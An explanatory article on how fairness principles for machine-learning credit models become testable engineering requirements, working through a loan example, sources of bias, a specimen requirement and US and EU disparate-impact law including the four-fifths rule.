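# Fairness and non-discrimination as engineering requirements in machine-learning systems

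## Background: predictions, errors and protected groups

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how automated predictions affect different groups of people and how to build systems that do not discriminate among them. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from records of past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such programs to decide on loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Under ethics frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI), such systems should be fair and not discriminate. This principle is too general to test, so engineers need a fairness requirement, which is a testable statement of how the system must treat groups or individuals, with a measure, a tolerance (the largest allowed difference between groups) and the evidence needed to check it.

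Lending is the standard example, partly because the decision is easy to state and partly because lenders adopted the technology early. Barr (2025), speaking for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recalled that one of its governors had noted in 1997 that AI was being used in consumer loan underwriting, which is deciding whom to lend to and on what terms. AI has since spread to business lending. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

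### From past cases to a score

A lender starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains the facts the lender had on the day of the application, such as income, debts and payment history, and whether the borrower later repaid. The facts are called features, and whether the borrower repaid is the target variable. A training algorithm searches for a formula that predicts the target from the features, and that formula is the model. The lender does not yet know whether a new applicant will repay, so it puts the applicant's features into the model and gets a number called the score. In the simplest case, the score estimates the probability that the applicant will repay.

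The textbook chapter *Classification* compares the ideal score to a lookup table. Suppose 100 past borrowers had the same income, debts and payment record as the new applicant, and 85 of them repaid. The table entry for that combination is 0.85, which is the applicant's score. In symbols, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where x is the applicant's features and Y = 1 means the loan is repaid.

No lender can fill in such a table. Twenty yes-or-no facts make more than a million combinations, and most of them will match no past borrower. The algorithm therefore approximates the table with a formula whose scores are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, which are 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. The method of least squares, for instance, picks the formula with the smallest sum of squared differences between score and outcome.

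So a score of 0.85 describes people who resemble the applicant in the features the lender recorded. If the lender uses different features, the comparison group changes too. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that one person can score higher than another with one choice of features and lower with a different choice, even though neither person has changed.

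### From a score to a decision

To turn scores into decisions, the lender usually sets a threshold, approving everyone whose score reaches it and refusing everyone else. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt built an interactive simulation of this step in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. Setting the threshold too low means lending to many people who default, while setting it too high means refusing many who would have repaid. No threshold avoids both mistakes, because some people with middling scores repay and others with the same scores do not.

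The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. In the simulation, a successful loan earns the bank 300 dollars and a default costs it 700. A loan to someone who repays with probability p brings in 300p − 700(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.7. A bank that trusts its scores would therefore set the threshold at 0.7 to maximize profit, or at 0.5 to maximize the number of correct decisions.

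Real cut-offs also imply relative costs for the two kinds of error. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, which corresponded to an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. For a lender that breaks even at that score, a bad loan costs about four and a half times as much as a missed good one (82 divided by 18). This calculation leaves out the effect on the applicant. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such calculations treat every wrongful refusal as equally harmful, whether the loan was for an education or a holiday home.

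### The loan example and its four outcomes

A yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome can end in four ways. Here "positive" means a prediction that the applicant will repay, which leads to approval. A true positive is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults. A true negative is a refused applicant who would have defaulted, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid.

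The meaning of these terms depends on what the model predicts. In a criminal court, the model usually predicts a new arrest, so a false positive is a person whom the court wrongly treats as dangerous, and that person bears the harm. In the loan example, a false positive is a loan that defaults. The lender loses money, and the borrower may also suffer because a default damages their credit record.

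For example, a lender might receive loan applications from 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 400 would. The lender scores everyone with the same model and approves 600 applicants from A and 400 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 |
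| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved and repay (true positives) | 480 | 320 |
| Approved and default (false positives) | 120 | 80 |
| Refused | 400 | 600 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negatives) | 120 | 80 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negatives) | 280 | 520 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here that outcome is repayment, and the base rate is 60% in A and 40% in B. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is also 60% in A and 40% in B. The two rates happen to match in this example, but selection rates depend on the lender's decisions, so a stricter threshold would lower them without changing the base rates.

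Group B's selection rate is two thirds of group A's, a ratio of 0.67. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found the same ratio for a marginalised subgroup in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, using a simple statistical model that had no access to sensitive attributes. The invented example has very high default rates, whereas Alcarva reports 15.2% over twelve months.

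Whether the lender treats group B worse depends on the measure. Group B gets 200 fewer loans than group A, but the lender makes fewer mistakes about its members, 160 against 240. Even a single count can look large or small depending on what it is divided by. The 120 defaulted loans in group A are 20% of the group's approvals but 30% of its members who would default. The formal fairness criteria differ mainly in which of these fractions they compare.

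The table also shows whether the 1,000 refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank never learns because it sees outcomes only for the loans it grants. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Mitchell and colleagues discuss two ways around it and have reservations about both. An analyst can extend the pattern found among approved applicants to the refused ones, but models often perform badly on people unlike any in their training data. Or the analyst can assume that if past decision-makers refused everyone with certain characteristics, all of those people would have defaulted. This assumption is convenient but unlikely to be true. The loan example includes made-up values for the missing outcomes so that every measure has an exact value.

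### Protected characteristics

Any threshold sorts people into groups, most of which raise no question of discrimination. Nobody objects in principle when a lender refuses people with large unpaid debts more often than people without them. Groups A and B do raise this question because they differ in a protected characteristic, a personal attribute such as race, sex or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. *Classification* describes these characteristics as socially salient categories that have served in the past as grounds for unjustified and systematically adverse treatment. The list is a product of history and varies between legal systems.

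Comparing two groups is also a simplification, because every applicant has a sex, an age and an ethnic origin at once. A system can treat women and Black applicants acceptably on average while treating Black women badly. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this point about US employment cases. Mitchell and colleagues recount that Black women lost these cases because they could not prove discrimination against women in general or against Black people in general.

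### How bias enters

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "biased data", a common explanation for unfair results, covers too many different faults to be a useful term. They illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates poorly, but collecting more records of women doesn't improve it. His records contain human assessors' ratings, not the candidates' actual ability, so adding more of them only repeats the assessors' prejudice.

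Her problem was unrepresentative data. A model is least reliable for the kinds of people least represented in its training data. Even a representative sample may include too few people from a small group for the model to learn from, since a group that makes up 5% of the population makes up about 5% of the sample. In lending, each person's record can also contain too little information. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes applicants whom lenders call "thin file", whose credit histories are too sparse for an accurate assessment. Hardt and colleagues found that the 2003 credit scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for minority groups, but it is unclear from their data whether scarce information was the reason.

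Accurate and complete records can still reflect the effects of past discrimination. US banks once refused loans, or charged more for them, in certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. The textbook chapter *Fairness* links such practices to present differences in wealth, citing Federal Reserve figures that show white families held on average 7.8 times as much wealth as Black families in 2019. People with less wealth miss more payments. A model can predict those missed payments without statistical error and still carry the old disadvantage into the next loan decision. More data will not help here, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no technical remedy.

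A badly chosen target variable introduces error before training starts. To predict default, for example, a lender must first define it. Hardt and colleagues counted a person as in default if they failed to pay any one debt for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months. At a credit-score cut-off of 620, that definition gives a default rate of 18%, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. A lender that trains on the broad definition and then decides on single loans is predicting the wrong outcome, and the mismatch may differ between groups. Features can also introduce error. Credit files record repayments to banks, but Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so the files may understate how reliably their members repay.

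Finally, a sound model can do harm in a setting it was not built for. Suresh and Guttag give the example of tools that estimate the risk of a future crime, which courts then use to help decide the length of a sentence, though nobody had tested them for that purpose. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, identifies a common form of this problem, in which a system goes from assisting a person to acting alone. A bank that once used a credit score to flag applications for a loan officer to reread is, in effect, using a different system when it lets the score trigger automatic refusals.

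Suresh and Guttag's own list also includes single models that fit no group well because they average over several, and test data that hide a failure. According to *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), a later version adds modelling choices that widen gaps in performance. The faults also combine. Group B's lower base rate could reflect poorer households, a credit file that omits half of what they repaid, or both, and the counts in the table would be the same.

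### Three questions for an engineering team

To make the lender's system fair, a team must first turn fairness from a value into a requirement that specifies the decision, the groups and the permitted difference between them. The team must also choose how to measure that difference, because comparing approvals gives a different answer from comparing mistakes for the same 2,000 applicants.

Another problem is finding protected characteristics and their proxies in the data. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected characteristic and can stand in for it in a decision. Lenders often do not hold the characteristic itself, and they may have ordinary reasons to use its proxies. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in underwriting.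 Lenders also ordinarily use employment to help predict repayment.

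## How a fairness principle becomes a requirement

Most published AI principles include fairness, worded broadly enough to cover a loan model, a medical scanner and a chatbot. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an appointed expert group, list "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" among seven conditions for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted principles in the same year that place fairness beside privacy, dignity and social justice. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, contains a principle that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises as safeguarding fairness and non-discrimination and making the benefits of AI available to all. Under the Australian Government's voluntary *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles*,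 AI systems "should not involve or result in unfair discrimination against individuals, communities or groups".

The Australian wording rules out unfair discrimination but doesn't define which discrimination is unfair. In the loan example, a lender that counts mistakes and a critic who counts approvals could both cite the principle, and it wouldn't settle their dispute.

The European expert group tried to make its guidelines more practical with a checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). A team using it answers whether it considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, consulted the communities affected, such as elderly people or people with disabilities, and has metrics to test its definition. But the checklist doesn't specify a metric, which groups to compare or how large a difference between them is acceptable, so a team could choose a poor definition,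 measure it precisely and still answer yes.

In *4. Fairness*, part of the Australian Government's pilot assessment form for public agencies, officials state whether they have clearly defined a fair outcome and have a way to measure it. The government's separate guidance, *5. Fairness*, recommends that they also document how they balanced competing priorities. A workbook from the Alan Turing Institute (2023), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, includes an exercise on using metrics to define fairness.

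A general framework can reasonably leave out the numbers, since no single measure suits both lending and medical diagnosis, but someone still has to supply them. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), an interview study of researchers and engineers at Australia's national science agency, describes a gap between high-level principles and the techniques developers can readily adopt.

### What counts as a requirement

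In software engineering, a requirement states what a system must do, or a quality it must have, in terms that someone can check against the finished system. "Every applicant receives a decision within two days" is a requirement because a tester can time it, while "the system is fast" is too vague to test. Engineers call qualities such as speed, security and reliability non-functional requirements, and software researchers now often include fairness among them.

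Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, give an example of an untestable requirement: a loan system "must ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A tester would not know whether to compare approvals or mistakes, or whether "financial background" means income, employment history or address. Read literally, the requirement would also stop the lender from asking whether an applicant can afford the loan.

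In their view, a well-specified requirement states whom it protects, which protected characteristics should not affect the decision, which facts the system may use even if the results are unequal, and which notion of fairness applies. Their example of a permitted fact is blindness, which can bar someone from taking a driving test. These are a good start, but a tester also needs a tolerance and a description of the evidence, and an organisation needs to know who must act on the result.

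The requirement also has to cover the whole system, not just the model, which is the easiest part to measure, because applicants are affected by the final decision. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank with two AI components. One checks identity and the risk of money laundering, and may lawfully use nationality and place of birth to produce a risk score. The other uses that score to set credit limits. An engineer who looked only at the second component's inputs would not see nationality listed, yet it could still affect the limits through the risk score.

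A fairness requirement for lending should apply to the final decision, after any override, because staff affect the outcome as well as the model. The textbook chapter *Fairness* describes research on police officers who used a crime-prediction model when it matched their own suspicions and ignored it when it did not. Even an unbiased model would have led to biased policing when used this way, and a loan officer who can override a score could bias lending in the same way. Staff can also make a bank's decisions fairer without any change to the model, for instance by reviewing applications from people with unusual employment if the model is less accurate for them.

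### From the decision to the target variable

Turning a fairness principle into a requirement starts with one decision and the harm it can do. A lender decides whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and whether to ask for more documents. Each of these decisions needs its own requirement, because the lender could approve two groups equally often and still charge one of them more. *Fairness* also separates harms of allocation, in which a system withholds a resource or gives worse service, from harms of representation, such as advertisements that associate Black-identifying names with crime. Counting approvals would not detect a stereotype in the lender's advertising.

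In the loan example, the harm is refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. A team worried about over-lending would write a separate requirement for loans that end in default.

The team next identifies the people affected, who are not only the applicants. The ALTAI checklist includes a question about people a system affects indirectly. For a loan, these include guarantors and family members, and perhaps people who never apply because they expect a refusal. Those who never apply don't appear in the application records, so the team can learn about them only by asking outside the bank.

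The team then has to examine the target variable, because most of the later measurements rely on it. A lender wants to know whether a person is creditworthy, but nobody can observe that directly, and the lender has only a record of payments. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes this gap in terms taken from the social sciences. An unobservable quantity such as creditworthiness is a construct, and a measurement has construct validity if it captures the intended construct.

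Checks on a measurement include whether it looks plausible, whether it covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with other measurements of the same thing, and what happens once people start to use it. Repayment is a plausible measure of creditworthiness, but it covers the concept imperfectly. Some borrowers default because the lender charged them a high rate, so their repayment record partly reflects the lender's own pricing.

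The best-known failure of this kind involved a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm's target variable was the cost of their future care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

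This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so their lower costs looked like better health. Selecting patients by illness instead of cost would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%.

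The algorithm had predicted costs about equally well for both races. A team that tested it only against costs, its target variable, would have found little wrong and might have certified it as fair. No fairness measure can fix a poorly chosen target, so teams have to check the target before choosing a measure.

### Groups, criterion and tolerance

The law lists protected characteristics, but the team has to turn that list into groups it can compare. It must decide how finely to divide ages or ethnic origins and which combinations, such as Black women, to examine. Finer divisions leave fewer people in each group, which weakens the evidence. A subgroup that makes up 5% of group B would contain about 20 people who would repay, so changing one decision would move their approval rate by about five percentage points.

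A fairness criterion requires some quantity to be equal across groups, and the choice of quantity should follow from the harm. If the harm is refusing people who would have repaid, the natural comparison is the share of such people whom the lender approves, called the true positive rate. Requiring this rate to be equal across groups is called equal opportunity. In the loan example, the lender approves 480 of the 600 people in group A who would repay and 320 of the 400 in group B, which is 80% in both. If the team saw the harm as unequal access to credit, it would compare selection rates, which are 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The team usually cannot satisfy every criterion at once, so it should record which one it chose and why.

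Two groups will almost never have exactly equal rates in a real sample, so the requirement needs a tolerance. The team must specify whether that tolerance is a difference or a ratio. Approval rates of 80% and 75% differ by five points, and so do rates of 10% and 5%, but in the second case one group is approved half as often as the other.

No framework or formula provides the right tolerance. Converting the tolerance into a number of people helps, because a percentage can make a serious harm look small. If 400 people in group B would repay, a tolerance of five percentage points allows the lender to refuse 20 more of them than it would at group A's rate, and the team has to be willing to defend those 20 refusals.

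### Evidence, ownership and failure

Equal opportunity is difficult to measure because the lender doesn't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. One remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants who fall below the threshold and record whether they repay. Some will default, and the lender will lose money, so the sample has to be small. If the lender defines repayment over 24 months, it will also have used a model for two years before it has full results. In the meantime, it needs an earlier warning sign, such as monthly selection rates.

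*Fairness* recommends measuring automatically when engineers change the software, in an audit before release, and continuously while the system runs. It also recommends making named people responsible for each task, because the work is easy to skip when responsibilities are unclear. The chapter reports that even companies that publicly promise fairness rarely hold anyone accountable for it.

The owner of a requirement needs enough authority to suspend the system. The organization should also write down what will happen if the system fails to meet the requirement, and do so before the first test, when nobody yet knows whose product a failure will delay. The response can be less than a full shutdown. For instance, a bank can hold back every refusal until a member of staff has reviewed it.

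### A specimen requirement

For the loan example, the core of a requirement could be that, among applicants who would repay, the lender's approval rates for groups A and B must not differ by more than five percentage points. The table lists all the requirement's parts.

| Part | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approval or refusal of a personal loan, after any override by a loan officer |
| Harm | Refusal of an applicant who would have repaid |
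| People affected | Everyone who submits a complete application, including joint applicants |
| Target variable | Repayment: no instalment on this loan falls 90 days overdue within 24 months |
| Groups | A and B, as applicants describe themselves |
| Criterion | Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) |
| Tolerance | A difference of five percentage points, in either direction |
| Evidence | Outcomes for at least 1,000 applicants per group, including a random sample from below the threshold whom the lender approves in order to learn their outcomes; the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the tolerance |
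| Timing | Before release on past applications, then every quarter |
| Owner | The head of credit risk, who can suspend the model |
| On failure | The model stops refusing applicants automatically, and loan officers review every refusal until a corrected model passes |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. If the requirement didn't call for this interval, a lender could pass by luck on a small sample.

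The target variable covers only this loan because the lender is not deciding on the applicant's other debts. The specimen requirement also permits the gap in selection rates between 60% and 40%. Someone who thinks that gap is the real injustice will find the requirement inadequate, and can point to the line they would change.

### Tools for writing requirements

Researchers have proposed several aids for filling in such a table. In *Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software*, Baresi and Criscuolo (2023) offer a taxonomy of interpretations of fairness and a decision tree for choosing among them, and report a preliminary trial in a real-world setting. *Fairness* mentions two similar existing guides, one from the auditing toolkit Aequitas and another from the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, in which a team states whether it wants equality in outcomes or in mistakes, and which mistakes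 matter more. A tree of this kind helps with the criterion line. Ramadan and colleagues object that existing taxonomies ignore context and do not lead to verifiable requirements.

*ReFAIR* (Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that reads user stories, the one-sentence feature descriptions that many software teams write, such as "as a loan officer, I want to estimate the risk of default". The program works out the field of application and the machine-learning task, looks both up in a database of personal attributes that earlier research linked to unfairness in that field or task, and recommends which attributes to watch.

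The program's recommendations exactly matched the reference answers for 11,969 (97%) of 12,401 stories covering 34 fields. ChatGPT had written the stories from the same catalogue of fields and tasks that supplied the reference answers, so the test shows that the program can recognise the field and the task, but not that it recommends the right attributes. Ferrara and colleagues also tried the program on 119 requirements written by 20 engineers. They had no reference answers for these, but noticed that the program did less well on vague stories from engineers who did not know the field well, who are probably the ones who most need the help.

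Ramadan and colleagues propose supporting the whole specification with knowledge graphs, which are databases that store concepts and the relations between them. One graph would hold general knowledge about fairness and the law, and another would hold knowledge about a field such as lending. An engineer would use the graphs to fill in the blanks of a sentence template, and a second tool would check the system's design against the resulting requirement. The idea comes from security engineering, where engineers can update such a graph when someone discovers a flaw in an encryption method, and then use it to update the requirements of systems that rely on the method. The fairness version is a research plan that nobody has yet evaluated.

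Technical standards mostly add procedure. IEEE 7003-2024, an engineering standard on algorithmic bias, has developers keep a "bias profile" that records how they considered bias over the system's life, including whom the system affects and which risks they found. ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international specification published in 2024, describes techniques for treating unwanted bias in models that sort cases or predict numbers. Neither supplies a tolerance that a lender could copy into its requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18283, which covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias, to support the EU's AI Act. It was still a draft at the end of 2025.

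### What teams do in practice

Most of the research on practice suggests that few teams write anything like the specimen. In an early study, Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found that academic work concentrated on correcting algorithms, while practitioners also needed help with other stages, such as collecting better data. *Fairness* draws on their work to list obstacles, most of them organisational. Volunteers do much of the work outside their official duties, companies cannot easily measure its success, and privacy rules can keep staff from seeing the protected characteristics they need for a test.

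In *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 117 practitioners who reported some experience with machine learning and fairness. In most sectors, respondents ranked fairness below other qualities such as accuracy and security, but in law they ranked it above accuracy. Only 17 people answered for economics, law and politics combined, so the results for finance rest on very few opinions. Since the survey reached people who already knew the subject, it may well overstate how much the average team cares about fairness. More than three quarters of respondents considered fairness work worthwhile at every stage of development, which suggests that its low rank comes more from competing priorities than from indifference.

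In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) reviewed 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles published outside academic journals, chosen from 400 search results, and extracted 686 relevant passages. Of the 78 passages that defined fairness requirements, 18 referred to non-discrimination or equal treatment in general terms, and only 8 used a statistical criterion such as equal true positive rates. Among the passages on managing fairness, 55 concerned training models and correcting bias, while 14 concerned requirements and policy. These counts reflect what people write about, which may differ from what they do, but an engineer who searched the web for help would mostly find advice on repairing a model and little on deciding what it should achieve.

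The makeup of the team might also matter. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) gave 27 pairs of software engineering students 24 user stories for an AI loan system. Eight stories promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. One of the threatening stories was to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Each pair rated every story from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority).

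The 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member averaged 6.92 clearly pro-fairness choices out of a possible 16, against 6.50 for the other 14 pairs. The paper's title claims more than this supports. The difference is less than half a story, the researchers ran no significance test, and they chose sexual orientation as the dividing line after the sessions because it happened to split the pairs evenly. The difference was also inconsistent, since the LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected more of the threatening stories (5.23 against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the helpful ones (1.69 against 2.21).

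Both groups rejected more than half of the features that threatened fairness, but gave top priority to only about a quarter of those that promoted it. If working engineers behave the same way, a team will often catch a discriminatory feature but never schedule the work of measuring fairness. As a remedy, *Fairness* suggests that every requirements document include a compulsory section on discrimination risks, protected attributes and fairness goals.

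### What a metric leaves out

Some critics think it is a mistake to translate a fairness principle into a technical requirement at all. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argues that computer scientists abstract away the social setting that gives fairness its meaning, and describes five traps that result. A team may model only the algorithm and forget the people who act on its output. It may reuse a solution in a setting where it does not fit. It may treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness, although fairness also involves procedure and remains open to dispute. It may overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people around it. Finally, it may assume that the best solution must involve technology.

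All five could happen to the lender. It could meet the specimen requirement while its staff treat applicants from group B with contempt, or it could copy the five-point tolerance into a mortgage product, where a refusal does far more damage. Meeting the requirement could even make matters worse. *Fairness* warns that an audited system can look objective, which makes the human biases around it harder to question.

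One reply is that a lender who refuses to choose a metric must still set a threshold, and any threshold will produce some difference between the groups, whether or not anyone measures it. People outside the bank can only challenge a number they can see. A requirement also doesn't have to compare rates. A rule that every refused applicant receives the main reasons within a week and can appeal to a person is as testable as a true positive rate. *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020) derives 36 norms from research on justice in organisations. They cover how people receive information and how an organisation treats them personally, as well as who gets what and by which procedure. Twelve participants who tried the method on a hypothetical loan system found it useful, mainly for reflection, and wrote an average of 3.75 requirements each.

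This reply works well against the first two traps, because a requirement that names the decision, the people and the setting is harder to misapply. Adding procedural requirements partly answers the complaint about formulas, and monitoring can detect some changes in behaviour. The reply does not help when the system should not be built at all, since a requirement describes a system that somebody has already decided to build. The bank's management decides whether to build it, and *Fairness* treats a willingness to abandon a project on ethical grounds as a strong sign that an organisation means what it says.

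## What discrimination law asks of a system

The specimen requirement lets the lender approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, as long as it approves the same share of the people in each group who would repay. A court might still object to that gap. Discrimination law determines which gaps a lender has to defend and what counts as a defence, but it is decades older than machine-learning credit models and does not use their error rates.

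### Treatment and impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The EU equivalents are direct and indirect discrimination. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives a ban on women becoming police officers as a clear example of disparate treatment. A minimum height for officers would have a disparate impact if the job didn't require it, because it would exclude more women than men.

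In the loan example, subtracting points from every applicant in group B would be disparate treatment. So would a loan officer overriding approvals because the applicants belong to B. If everyone faces the same model and threshold, and nobody chose either to keep B out, a refused applicant can claim only disparate impact.

Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires malice. A lender that feeds ethnic origin into its model because it improves the predictions is still treating people differently because of their ethnic origin, and the improved accuracy does not excuse it. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the European Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, although the insurers had statistics to support the difference. EU law allows only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination, while a good enough reason can justify indirect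 discrimination. US employment law likewise rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

Different statutes apply to different decisions. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans, and the Fair Housing Act covers home loans. In the EU, directives on race (2000) and sex (2004) cover services such as lending as well as jobs. Title VII has the most detailed test for disparate impact, so it is the best example to use here, with the lender in place of the employer.

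### The American test

The disparate-impact test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote a version of the test into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the test's three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that argues for narrowing the test.

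A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity, not just that the totals are unequal. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most of the better jobs went to white people, but the Supreme Court required them to identify which hiring practice was responsible. In the loan example, the claimant would point to the model, the threshold or a single rule, such as a minimum of two years with the same employer.

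The burden then moves to the employer, which must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A lender would try to show that its score predicts repayment. The choice of target variable matters again here, because an accurate model can still be predicting the wrong thing. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the legal question for any hiring tool is whether it measures what the job requires. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

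If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative.

### The four-fifths rule

The statute sets no threshold for how large a disparity must be. The EEOC and three other federal bodies supplied a working threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Group B's selection rate is 0.67 of group A's, so the lender fails the test. It would have to approve 480 people from B instead of 400 to reach 0.80.

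Agencies use this rule only to decide when to look more closely, though engineers often code it as a definition of discrimination. The Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.80 may mean little when the numbers are small. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but hiring two more women would have closed the gap. A ratio above 0.80 can still be evidence of discrimination when the difference is statistically and practically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 50% and 49% differ by more than chance would explain, though a court might find one percentage point too small to matter.

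The ratio also depends on which outcome the team counts. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.89, which passes. But it refuses 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, so members of the second group are refused twice as often.

The four-fifths rule does not determine whether a practice is lawful. A practice that passes can still be unlawful, and an employer can still justify one that fails. The Guidelines also concern employment. A lender can use the ratio as a warning sign, but no lending statute makes 0.80 a safe harbour.

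### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third step of the test used to be hard for complainants, who had to propose another way for an organization to run its business. Machine learning changes this, because a training algorithm can produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Changing the features, the random starting point or the algorithm's settings may be enough to produce another such model.

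The lender's current model approves 1,000 people, of whom 800 repay and 200 default. A second model could have the same totals but distribute them differently.

| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 600 (480 repay, 120 default) | 520 (440 repay, 80 default) |
| Group B approved | 400 (320 repay, 80 default) | 480 (360 repay, 120 default) |
| All loans repaid | 800 | 800 |
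| All loans in default | 200 | 200 |
| Ratio of selection rates, B to A | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80% and 80% | 73% and 90% |

If every loan is the same size and price, the two models earn the lender the same amount. The alternative is clearly less discriminatory when measured by selection rates, and the lender would struggle to explain why the business needs the current model. But the alternative fails the specimen requirement, because it approves 90% of the people in group B who would repay and only 73% of those in group A. So a team that based its requirement on equal opportunity and never calculated selection rates could miss the alternative that a claimant would bring to court.

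Whether a given lender could use an equally accurate but less discriminatory model is an empirical question. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that many different models can be equally accurate at the same task, and that less discriminatory alternatives are therefore common enough that the law should require companies to look for them. A developer who optimises only for accuracy has no reason to choose the least discriminatory of the accurate models. The developer also has the data and computing equipment needed for the search, which a refused applicant lacks.

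Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. Their method minimises a chosen gap between groups, subject to hard limits on the errors the lender can accept. It either returns a better model or proves that none exists. Without such a proof, a lender could report only that it had looked and found nothing. The proof covers only linear models with the given features and data, so a different kind of model might still do better.

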